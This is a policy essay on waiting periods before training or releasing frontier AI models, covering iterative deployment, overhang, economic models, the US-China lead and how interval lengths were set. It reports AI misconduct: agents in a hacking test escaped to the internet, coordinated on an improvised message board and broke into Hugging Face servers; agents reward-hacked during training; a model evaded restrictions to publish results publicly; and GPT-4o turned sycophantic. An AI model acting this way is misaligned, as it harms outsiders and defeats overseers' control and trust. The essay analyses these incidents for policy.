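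The specialists in these examples could act on a technical forecast, but most organisations would need more specific instructions. A hospital would not know what to do if told only that a more capable model is coming, but it could act on a notice that attackers will probably be able to exploit a certain kind of medical device by August, with a list of settings to change and updates to install. The government could send such notices during a release hold, based on what testers had found, without giving hospitals access to the model.

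A public notice also reaches followers, and some may start work as soon as they learn that a capability is possible. If Heron's followers needed only that knowledge, a public announcement on 1 March would cancel the 30 days the hold had added to the buffer. Officials could limit the problem by telling software suppliers first, in confidence, and warning the public once patches were available.

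## Learning from deployment and the cost of delay

Developers learn about a model by releasing it, and a waiting period delays that learning. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI became world-changing in a single jump, a company could only prepare for that moment and treat its current models with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI took this approach in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems instead, and thinks it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

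As an argument against waiting periods, iterative deployment depends on four claims:

1. Some faults appear only when many people use a model.
2. The harm these faults cause is small, and the developer can reverse it.
3. The lessons also apply to the next, more capable model.
4. Delay withholds the lessons, and testing can't replace them.

Wide use can reveal rare faults that testing is likely to miss. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who ran 3,000 conversations would have about a 3% chance of seeing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, about 5,000 of them would receive the dangerous advice in the first week. That would make the fault easier to find, but it justifies learning from deployment only if the harm is small.

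OpenAI qualifies its position by calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and saying it may limit riskier models to trusted users. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, still objected that the statement favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

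### Belrose's case against a pause

After the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, the researcher Nora Belrose made a broader argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose observes that engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time, so they have to notice faults, correct them and check the result. Belrose argues that a pause at the level of GPT-4 would force alignment researchers to test their ideas only on models they could already control fairly well.

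Her evidence is the period before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. Many worked on theory instead, and she considers most of the results useless or misleading. She expects a pause would bring back those conditions.

Others in the debate thought Belrose undervalued the early theory. Some preferred a pause shortly before models become dangerous, when researchers would have much better models to study. One reader of her essay rejected her view that supporters of a pause bear the burden of proof, arguing that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe.

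Her argument applies more to a training gate than to a release hold. During a hold, the developer's researchers and any official testers can still study the new model, so they miss only what public use would have revealed.

Belrose also argued that training would tend to remove a model's secret hostile plans, because such plans don't help it earn good ratings. That argument doesn't cover misbehaviour that does earn rewards. OpenAI later found that some of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had cheated during training and received high rewards for it, which probably strengthened the habit.

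### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal that used customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

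Within three days, wide use exposed sycophancy that OpenAI's formal tests had missed. The company then began adding tests for it to its release process. It also recognised that many people now relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Laboratory tests could hardly have revealed that change.

But before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so it went ahead. Waiting a few weeks would have given OpenAI time to measure what had bothered the testers, but this would have helped only if someone had decided to do it. A law on new frontier models also might not have covered an update to a model that was almost a year old.

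Reversing the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could do in a day, couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites Rolling Stone's accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It adds that the update worsened an existing problem and that nobody knows how often it happens. The harm may have been small relative to the number of users, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

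### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in OpenAI's tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's unreleased research prototype was mainly responsible. Agents taking a hacking test found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages, then broke into outside systems while looking for answers. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on general release, played a smaller part.

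Discovering this fault did not require millions of customers, and the investigation produced specific lessons. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. It also requires monitoring of the models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools.

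The agents still harmed outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. A release hold would not have prevented this.

OpenAI also had time to learn before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. METR and Redwood Research later investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their investigation didn't cover the earlier warnings. Giving testers more time achieves little if nobody has to act on what they find.

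Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that OpenAI protected its public products better than its tests. In later experiments, the model was over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computers when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If experience with customers helped OpenAI develop those protections, the company had already learned part of the solution from deployment but failed to use it internally.

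### Larger steps between models

A waiting period can also make successive public models differ more from each other. If development continues in the meantime,

step between releases = growth rate × interval between releases

Frontier models have recently improved by close to 15 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 15 points a year, each new model would score about 4 points higher than the last with quarterly releases and 15 points higher with annual releases. The annual gap is more than twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A developer releasing annually would have to apply what it learned from public use of one model to a model 15 points stronger.

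The effect depends on the rule. The last row of this table assumes a training gate that halves the rate of progress.

| Rule | Growth per year | Interval | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, quarterly releases | 15 points | 3 months | About 4 points |
| 90-day hold on every model | 15 points | 3 months | About 4 points |
| One-year minimum interval | 15 points | 12 months | 15 points |
| One-year interval and training gate | 7.5 points | 12 months | 7.5 points |

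A fixed hold doesn't change the steps between releases, but it delays feedback from deployment by 90 days. By then, the developer may be training a model that is almost 4 points better. The year of study in *Rolling Thresholds* would make up for some of the feedback lost under annual releases.

### Overhang

A mandated wait before training can itself cause a large jump when it ends. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve while developers wait, so the first training run afterwards may be much bigger than the last one before the wait. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. Belrose calculates that if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. A government could lift the pause gradually, but she doubts that a careful schedule would be politically feasible.

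For shorter waits, the same growth rate gives an increase of 7% in 90 days and 32% in a year. Better algorithms add to this. If the total cost of reaching a given capability falls fourfold a year, as CNAS projected, a developer could get about 1.4 times as much from the same budget after 90 days and four times as much after a year. Overhang is therefore a much stronger objection to a long training pause than to a short one. A release hold doesn't create this kind of overhang, because training continues.

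Two historical cases lend some support to the objection. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the most powerful ever. In AI, the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Its makers had trained it on two gaming chips, which most of the field had not yet used for this purpose.

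Other interruptions ended without a sudden jump in progress. The Second World War halted attempts on the land speed record from 1939 to 1947, while engines improved enormously. The first new record was about 7% faster than the old one, whereas the record had risen 23% in the four years before the war. Biologists who paused some genetic-engineering experiments in 1974 returned to them gradually, under containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

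The Soviet case is probably the closest to a pause in AI training, because weapons designers kept working while the tests stopped. AI developers would likewise keep buying chips and improving algorithms during a pause. The biologists' return suggests a remedy, which is to raise the limit on training size in steps, as *Rolling Thresholds* proposes.

### Two economic models of waiting

Economists have studied how quickly society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover the harm.

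Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology with faster growth. It may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that adopted it would then be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If μ is the current estimate of the probability that the technology is disastrous, it falls at the rate

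λ × μ × (1 − μ)

where λ is how quickly a disaster would arrive if one were coming.

In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the technology couldn't switch back. The damage in an affected industry is one to five times that industry's output. The best policy is to begin with the least dangerous industries and take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere. If the technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth makes a disaster worse and puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it.

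Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly, because they ignore some of the damage to others. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve on this by barring the technology from the industries where it is most dangerous until the risk had fallen enough.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the risk only through the passage of time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Under their assumptions, 90 days without a disaster would lower the estimated risk only from 20% to 19.8%, even though learning without use would seem to favour a waiting period. Their result supports spreading adoption over decades. To justify a 90-day hold, testing would have to reveal far more than the passage of time does. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions and note that early use might help people learn about misuse.

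Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes use the source of learning. A planner decides how widely society should use AI now, then decides again in a second period. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each period but, if AI turns out to be harmful, also causes a larger damage *d*. The chance of discovering the harm rises in proportion to use. If the planner can reverse the decision, full use from the start is worthwhile when

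μ < (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb)

Here μ is the probability that AI is harmful, and δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period. Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof imply a plus sign.

If *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and δ is 0.9, a planner who couldn't learn from deployment would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 25%. Learning raises that limit to 39%. At a probability of 35%, full use produces an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period. But the planner then knows whether AI is harmful and continues only if it isn't. This adds an expected 0.585, for a net gain of 0.185. If the planner couldn't reverse adoption, the best choice at 35% would be to adopt nothing.

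Gans compares learning from use with "lab learning", which doesn't require adoption. The table shows how each affects early adoption, relative to having no way to learn.

| How people discover harm | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit, possibly faster if not |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit, otherwise no change |

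He expects laboratory tests to work best when a product behaves the same way in use as it does in the laboratory. They can miss effects that depend on how people respond, such as those of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes behaviour over time. OpenAI's two cases fit this distinction fairly well. GPT-4o's sycophancy mattered because of its effects on people, while the agents' willingness to break into other computers appeared during a test. A waiting period is therefore easier to justify for finding dangerous abilities than for finding faults in how a model interacts with its users.

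### Releasing in stages

Staged access lets a developer learn from some users before everyone has the model. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Gans's formal model understates the value of such experiments if a small share of users can reveal most faults. In the example above, if use by 1% of people were enough to reveal the harm, the planner's expected gain would rise from 0.185 to 0.581. For ChatGPT in spring 2025, 1% of users was 5 million people. Among them, a fault in one conversation out of 100,000 would have appeared about 50 times a week.

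OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version in February, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full version in November. The intervals gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to look for misuse. However, two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August, and OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn any of its versions because it had released their weights. Brundage, who worked on the release, regards it as an early example of iterative deployment, contrary to OpenAI's later account.

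By 2026, developers were staging access mainly by giving some users a model before others, as in Project Glasswing and the GPT-5.6 preview. Some stages were entirely internal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staff trial of a model designed to work alone for long periods. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's messaging system, but it spent an hour getting around its restrictions and published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access while it added tests and monitoring, then restored limited use.

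OpenAI concluded that this experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But the users were its own staff, so a hold on release wouldn't have stopped it from learning the same lessons. The episode is better evidence for limited, monitored use than for early public release.

A small group of early users can also miss problems that the public would find. Engineers at a few partner companies probably would not have seen how the GPT-4o update affected someone who relied on the model for emotional support. OpenAI did test the update with ordinary users, but it mainly measured whether they liked the model. To be useful, a limited release needs users who resemble the eventual public, a measure of harm as well as satisfaction, and someone with the authority to stop the wider release.

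A law could include stages of limited use in the waiting period. During a 30-day hold, for example, a developer might spend ten days on monitored use by staff and ten on access for vetted partners, then offer the model to 1% of customers for the last ten. A model with dangerous hacking abilities would have to skip the customer stage, since 1% of customers could be 5 million people, and a group that large would include some criminals. Any open-weight release would have to come last.

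## Other countries and the race objection

A government can order its own developers to wait, but it usually can't order foreign ones to do the same. The race objection is that a country that imposes a wait falls behind countries that don't, and somebody still builds the dangerous model. The risk then moves abroad instead of falling, and it may rise if the foreign developer is less careful. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, giving the American version of the objection: the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really ..."

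The race objection holds only if foreign developers are close enough to catch up during the wait and keep advancing quickly while American developers do not. A waiting period could also push activity abroad (leakage), which would weaken the country's competitive position even if no foreign developer sped up.

### How activity leaks abroad

Chinese companies have shown how easily training can move to another country. After the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could then rent time on those chips. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by IFP that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, and smuggled chips another fifth.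 An American developer required to wait before training a model could likewise rent a data centre in a country without that requirement.

A law can prevent this by applying to a company wherever its machines are. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' rental of computing power. As The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A training gate written the same way would cover an American developer's training runs in Malaysia.

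A release hold that protects only domestic customers gives developers a reason to launch abroad first. In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries but left out the European Union, where it still had to satisfy data protection regulators. Google launched Bard there two months later. If a model is hosted, the main drawback is that customers at home wait while others use it, but open weights released in any country can be downloaded everywhere, which defeats the hold. The hold therefore has to cover every release by a domestic developer, wherever the customers live.

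A US waiting period would still not cover foreign models. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models' weights, and 80,000 Hours reports that these models are popular in the US too. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on one widely used index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Some American customers would switch to such models during a hold. But the held model's predecessor would stay on sale, and since open-weights models trail by roughly four to six months, a 90-day hold would shrink the American lead without eliminating it. Congress could bar American cloud companies from offering unreviewed foreign models, but people could still download them.

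There is less evidence about staff. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. A long American pause might increase that number. A Shanghai investor told Mint that China's best engineers might change jobs or emigrate if they can't get chips. If researchers follow computing power, few would leave an American company over a release hold, because they would still have chips and plenty of work.

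Foreign companies can also train their own models on the answers of another company's model, a practice called distillation, with or without a waiting period. On 8 September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively, The Korea Times reported. Anthropic disclosed in February that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, and in September it attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress.

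A release hold temporarily cuts off this source, because outsiders can't copy answers from a model they can't use. The hold doesn't stop spies from stealing the model's parameters. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* says little about theft, as its author conceded to a commenter. AI Futures Project argues that slowing development while quickly improving security could leave the US with a larger lead once models become superhuman, because China could no longer steal each advance soon after it happened.

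### Leakage between American states

A waiting period in a single American state would be easier to avoid than a national one. A developer in San Francisco could move a training run from California to Texas without relocating any employees. China would gain nothing from the move, so the race objection doesn't apply. But California would lose control over the run, and its residents would still be exposed to any harm the model caused.

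A state could reduce this leakage by regulating sales to its residents, wherever the developer trains its models. This would not cover internal deployment in other states. AI Futures Project assumes federal enforcement but thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its proposals. A federal law would end leakage between states but not leakage to other countries.

### Estimates of the American lead

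Analysts usually measure the American lead by finding when an American model first scored as well as today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI's figures put the average lag at about seven months, according to ChinaTalk. Those figures are based on public release dates, but American developers often keep their best models internal for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese developers release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead.

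IFP instead estimated the American lead from computing power. ChinaTalk reports that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, IFP calculated that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, partly from DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, that copying through distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months match the observed lag well, but there is little evidence on how much distillation helps.

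Recent restrictions may already be increasing the lead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weights models were three to six months behind, and suggests the gap could reach nine months as chip rules and defences against distillation take effect. Tencent's president has said the company will train its models more slowly, according to Mint.

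*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, instead put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. A percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise, and the percentage depends heavily on the test. On Artificial Analysis's index in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%. A recent change to that index's method had slightly lowered Chinese scores.

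| Estimate | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 4–8 months | Its judgement of raw capabilities |
| Epoch AI | About 7 months | Release dates of comparable models |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | Epoch AI's figure plus time models spend inside companies |
| IFP | About 13 months without distillation, 6.5 with it | Computing power |
| Mozilla | 3–6 months | Open-weights models, September 2026 |
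| Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 months | Expected effect of recent restrictions |

### Whether slowing the US would slow China

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that what matters for pacing is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down. The size of the US lead doesn't determine how quickly China would close it. The paper divides Chinese capabilities into those China develops with its own chips, researchers and data, and those it gets from the US through distillation, smuggling, espionage, returning researchers and bought training material.

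AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. Given a lead of four to eight months, this implies China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of the current American pace. The group expects China to slow because its companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer American algorithms to use.

ChinaTalk compares following a leading lab to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. Besides using distillation, a follower can often buy specialised datasets and practice tasks for far less than the leading lab paid for them new a few months earlier. It can also skip experiments that the leading lab has already shown to be useless.

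A waiting period's effect on the American lead depends on whether the law restricts training or release. If American developers keep training but hold each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers must wait six months longer to copy it. ChinaTalk expects the true gap, which includes unreleased models, to stay about the same or even widen. The gap between released models might shrink at first, since Chinese developers would still be finishing models that drew on earlier American releases.

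Limits on computing power would shorten the American labs' lead, but by less than one might expect. If 16 times the computing power gives a 13-month lead and every doubling counts equally, each doubling adds about three months. Halving the American labs' computing power would then eventually shorten their lead by about three months, before counting any slowdown in China. Cutting it to a sixteenth would erase the lead.

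The AI Futures Project's claim would be wrong if Chinese developers made most of their progress themselves. DeepSeek has trained strong models with a fraction of the computing power its American competitors use. ChinaTalk doubts that this efficiency will make up for China's shortage of chips, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and also adopt Chinese innovations.

The claim would also fail if American companies had already stopped Chinese developers from copying their models, because a slowdown would then deprive China of little more. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But if those defences last, China should also fall further behind, which would give the US more time to wait. The defences may not last, though. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies.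 And even if a company hides its model's reasoning, a Chinese developer can still collect the code the model writes and run it to see whether it works.

A badly chosen rule could slow only American developers. Under AI Futures Project's nine-month age rule, a Chinese competitor could buy access to a new American model through a reseller and distil it or use it for AI research while the model's maker was still waiting to do so. The rule would need strict controls on foreign access to prevent this.

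### Access to the American market

*Rolling Thresholds* relies on market access to make foreign developers comply. Drug companies often abandon a drug that the FDA wouldn't approve, even if their own regulator would, because the American market is so profitable. The author expects AI companies to do the same, since a frontier training run costs too much to waste on a model they can't sell in the US. Other governments might defer to the American regulator, as some do to the FDA, and the US could restrict chip exports to countries that refused to cooperate.

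The drug comparison supports only part of this. After Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962, new drugs often reached British patients before American ones, sometimes years earlier. The size of the American market gave companies a reason to seek FDA approval eventually, but it didn't stop them from selling elsewhere first.

Restricting market access also has little effect on a developer that gives its model away, because it has few sales to lose. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and their users are mostly in China. A ban on unapproved models would hurt American companies that build on Chinese open weights more than it would hurt the Chinese developers.

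It also doesn't stop a developer from using a model internally. One commenter on *Rolling Thresholds* worried that an unapproved model might do existing work with a tenth of the resources. The company could then profit from selling cheaper software or new drug designs, and a customs officer couldn't tell which model had designed a drug.

### A two-country example

Suppose country A could build a powerful model today, with a 10% chance that it causes a disaster. A six-month training gate would reduce that chance to 6%. Country B won't wait, and its version would carry a 20% risk. Assume for now that only the first such model matters, because whoever has it can prevent or outcompete the other. A makes no progress during the wait, so B catches up after

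A's lead ÷ B's speed

where a speed of 1 is A's normal pace. The table shows which country gets there first if A waits, and the resulting risk.

| A's lead | B slows to half speed | B continues at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | B, after 4 months: 20% | B, after 2 months: 20% |
| 4 months | A, after 6 months: 6% | B, after 4 months: 20% |
| 8 months | A, after 6 months: 6% | A, after 6 months: 6% |

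The risk without a wait is 10%, so waiting lowers the risk with an eight-month lead and raises it with a two-month lead. With a four-month lead, the effect depends on whether B's progress relies on A's, and waiting lowers the expected risk only if the chance that B slows to half speed is above about 71%.

The assumption that only the first model matters makes a large difference. If both countries eventually built the model and each was a separate danger, the total risk would be 28% without the wait and about 25% with it, whatever the lead. Someone making the race objection therefore has to explain what a country gains by being first. For example, it might be able to defend itself against the other country's model or impose its own political system on others.

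### Waiting alone, conditionally or by agreement

A country acting alone can impose a waiting period immediately and lift it whenever it likes. AI Futures Project thinks this could give the US at most about a year of extra time, but expects the experience to help if other countries join later. China might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI to be safe. If Chinese dominance seemed imminent, the US could speed up again.

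A national law would also solve part of the problem of racing between companies. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. He now wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. This would delay US competitors equally, but not Chinese developers.

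Conditional waiting periods apply only while others wait too, or while the lead is large enough. Anthropic's June pledge to slow down depended on every competitor doing the same. Tech Trenches points out that such a pledge never takes effect if even one competitor refuses. A law could instead require developers to wait unless the government finds that a foreign competitor is catching up. AI Futures Project suggests flexible risk limits, with the US matching similar Chinese regulation and loosening its own if China accelerates.

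The lead would be hard to measure. If a law suspended the wait whenever the lead fell below six months, the wait would have been suspended under Mozilla's September estimate but not under ChinaTalk's. Developers who wanted to release sooner would have a strong incentive to overstate Chinese progress, and much of the evidence about foreign labs would be secret.

AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, because competitors would slow down together. It would also take longer to arrange, since the US and China would have to agree on auditors and find ways to detect hidden data centres. Without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily to reassure the other. The unused chips would also create an overhang if the agreement collapsed. If countries adopted matching rules, release holds would be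 easier to check than training gates, because anyone can see when a company releases a model, although not when it finished training.

### The American and Chinese positions since September

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. Neither quoted statement mentions a waiting period.

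Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that before the incident channel can work, each government would have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

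Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could eventually make matching reviews easier. But when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main result Bessent reported was an agreement that a human should always be involved in major military decisions.

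Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Chinese state news agency account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China already requires its companies to register public chatbots before launch, but it hasn't offered to coordinate that wait with the US. Trump told the regional summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Bessent said the next day that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

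## How the length of the interval has been justified

Few people who propose a waiting period have derived its length from anything, including the American lead over China, which could in principle limit how long developers wait. The table lists the main proposed lengths and the reasons their proponents have offered.

| Length | Where it comes from | Reason for that length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Some AI companies, May 2026 | Models develop quickly; nothing specific to 14 |
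| Up to 30 days | Executive Order 14409 | None in the order |
| 30 days, plus a possible 30 | American AI Security Act | None reported |
| Up to 90 days | Unsigned draft of the order | None in the draft |
| At least six months | Open letter of March 2023 | Time to agree on safety protocols, with no estimate of how long that takes |
| Six months of review | *Rolling Thresholds* | Enough time to evaluate the models |
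| Nine months | AI Futures Project | A best guess |
| One year of study | *Rolling Thresholds* | Time to test theories and design new tests |
| An "extra year or two" | Dario Amodei | Apparently a total to gain, not a wait before each model |

*Rolling Thresholds* comes closest to deriving a number, since its author would shorten the six-month review if regulators learned to test models faster. But it doesn't estimate how long the tests would take. AI Futures Project first gives the number in its age rule as X, then suggests "perhaps 9 months".

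Amodei's "extra year or two" is hard to compare with the other figures if it means extra time overall. Release holds of 90 days can't add up to a year because they overlap, but training gates can. Four successive 90-day gates would delay the next model by about a year.

### From 90 days to "up to 30"

The executive order is the only case with a detailed public record of how the number of days changed. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full draft that President Trump declined to sign on 21 May 2026. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The signed text in the Federal Register has the same clause with 30 days instead of 90, and neither version includes a reason for its limit.

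In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said agencies wanted the time to test models more thoroughly than before. The official said they had needed "a lot of hand holding" from the companies in earlier reviews but now felt ready to work alone. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* also described the period as time for agencies, including the Pentagon, to scrutinise the models. These are good reasons for a longer review than before, but they would justify 60 or 120 days as well as 90.

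Two sources told Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, that some companies preferred a shorter period, "such as 14 days". Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, citing The Information and other outlets, also reports a push for 14 days. Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models before they launch*, reports the industry's general argument that models develop too quickly for a long review. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* adds that industry representatives expected the longer period to slow product releases. None of these sources explains how officials could finish a review in two weeks.

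Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports a more specific objection. A tech industry source asked whether giving the US government a model for up to 90 days would stop the company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The worry makes sense because the draft order gave the government access before everyone else. If the public release date stayed the same, a longer period of government access would leave partners less time to prepare.

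Trump said he had postponed the signing because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks had reportedly raised the same concern with him and a second one, that a voluntary review would become mandatory. Shortening the review does not address the second concern. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR Group, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change to 30 days a "minor win" for the industry but said the fear of a mandatory system remained.

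WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* gives the fullest account of what happened next. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Senior officials met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks dialling in. People familiar with the discussions said Trump approved the order that night because he felt there was "enough industry buy-in for a 30-day window". In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source said that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the review voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory.

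All these accounts depend on unnamed sources, some of whom had reason to exaggerate their own side's influence. But the two texts support the view that 30 days was a compromise. The agencies' tasks barely changed while their time fell by two-thirds, so at most one of the two periods can have been based on an estimate of the work. No official in any of the accounts explains why 30 days would be enough.

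### Five kinds of reason

Basing the interval on **the time the work takes** requires a list of tests, an estimate of how long each will take, a decision about which can run at the same time, and an allowance for repairs. In the example from the discussion of testing, four weeks of testing followed by one 18-day repair would give 46 days. Officials could check such an estimate against past reviews if agencies recorded how long each step took.

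A government that bases the length of the wait on **the time others need to prepare** has to decide whom it wants to protect and how many of them must be ready. Suppose software makers need 45 days to patch the flaws that a new model can exploit, and 80% of hospitals install the patches within another 45. A government that wanted 80% of hospitals protected before release would then need a 90-day wait, provided it told the software makers about the flaws on the first day. If it wanted 95% protected, the wait might be much longer, since the slowest hospitals can take much longer than the rest.

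A country can also calculate **the lead it can spend**. It needs to know its lead, how fast the follower would advance during the wait, and how much of the lead it wants to keep:

longest total wait = (lead − reserve) ÷ follower's speed

If the follower is slowed to half the leader's normal pace, a leader with a six-month lead could stop for eight months and still have two months in reserve. *Rolling Thresholds* uses the same kind of reasoning without giving a number. The aim is a calendar fast enough to discourage other countries from investing heavily in overtaking.

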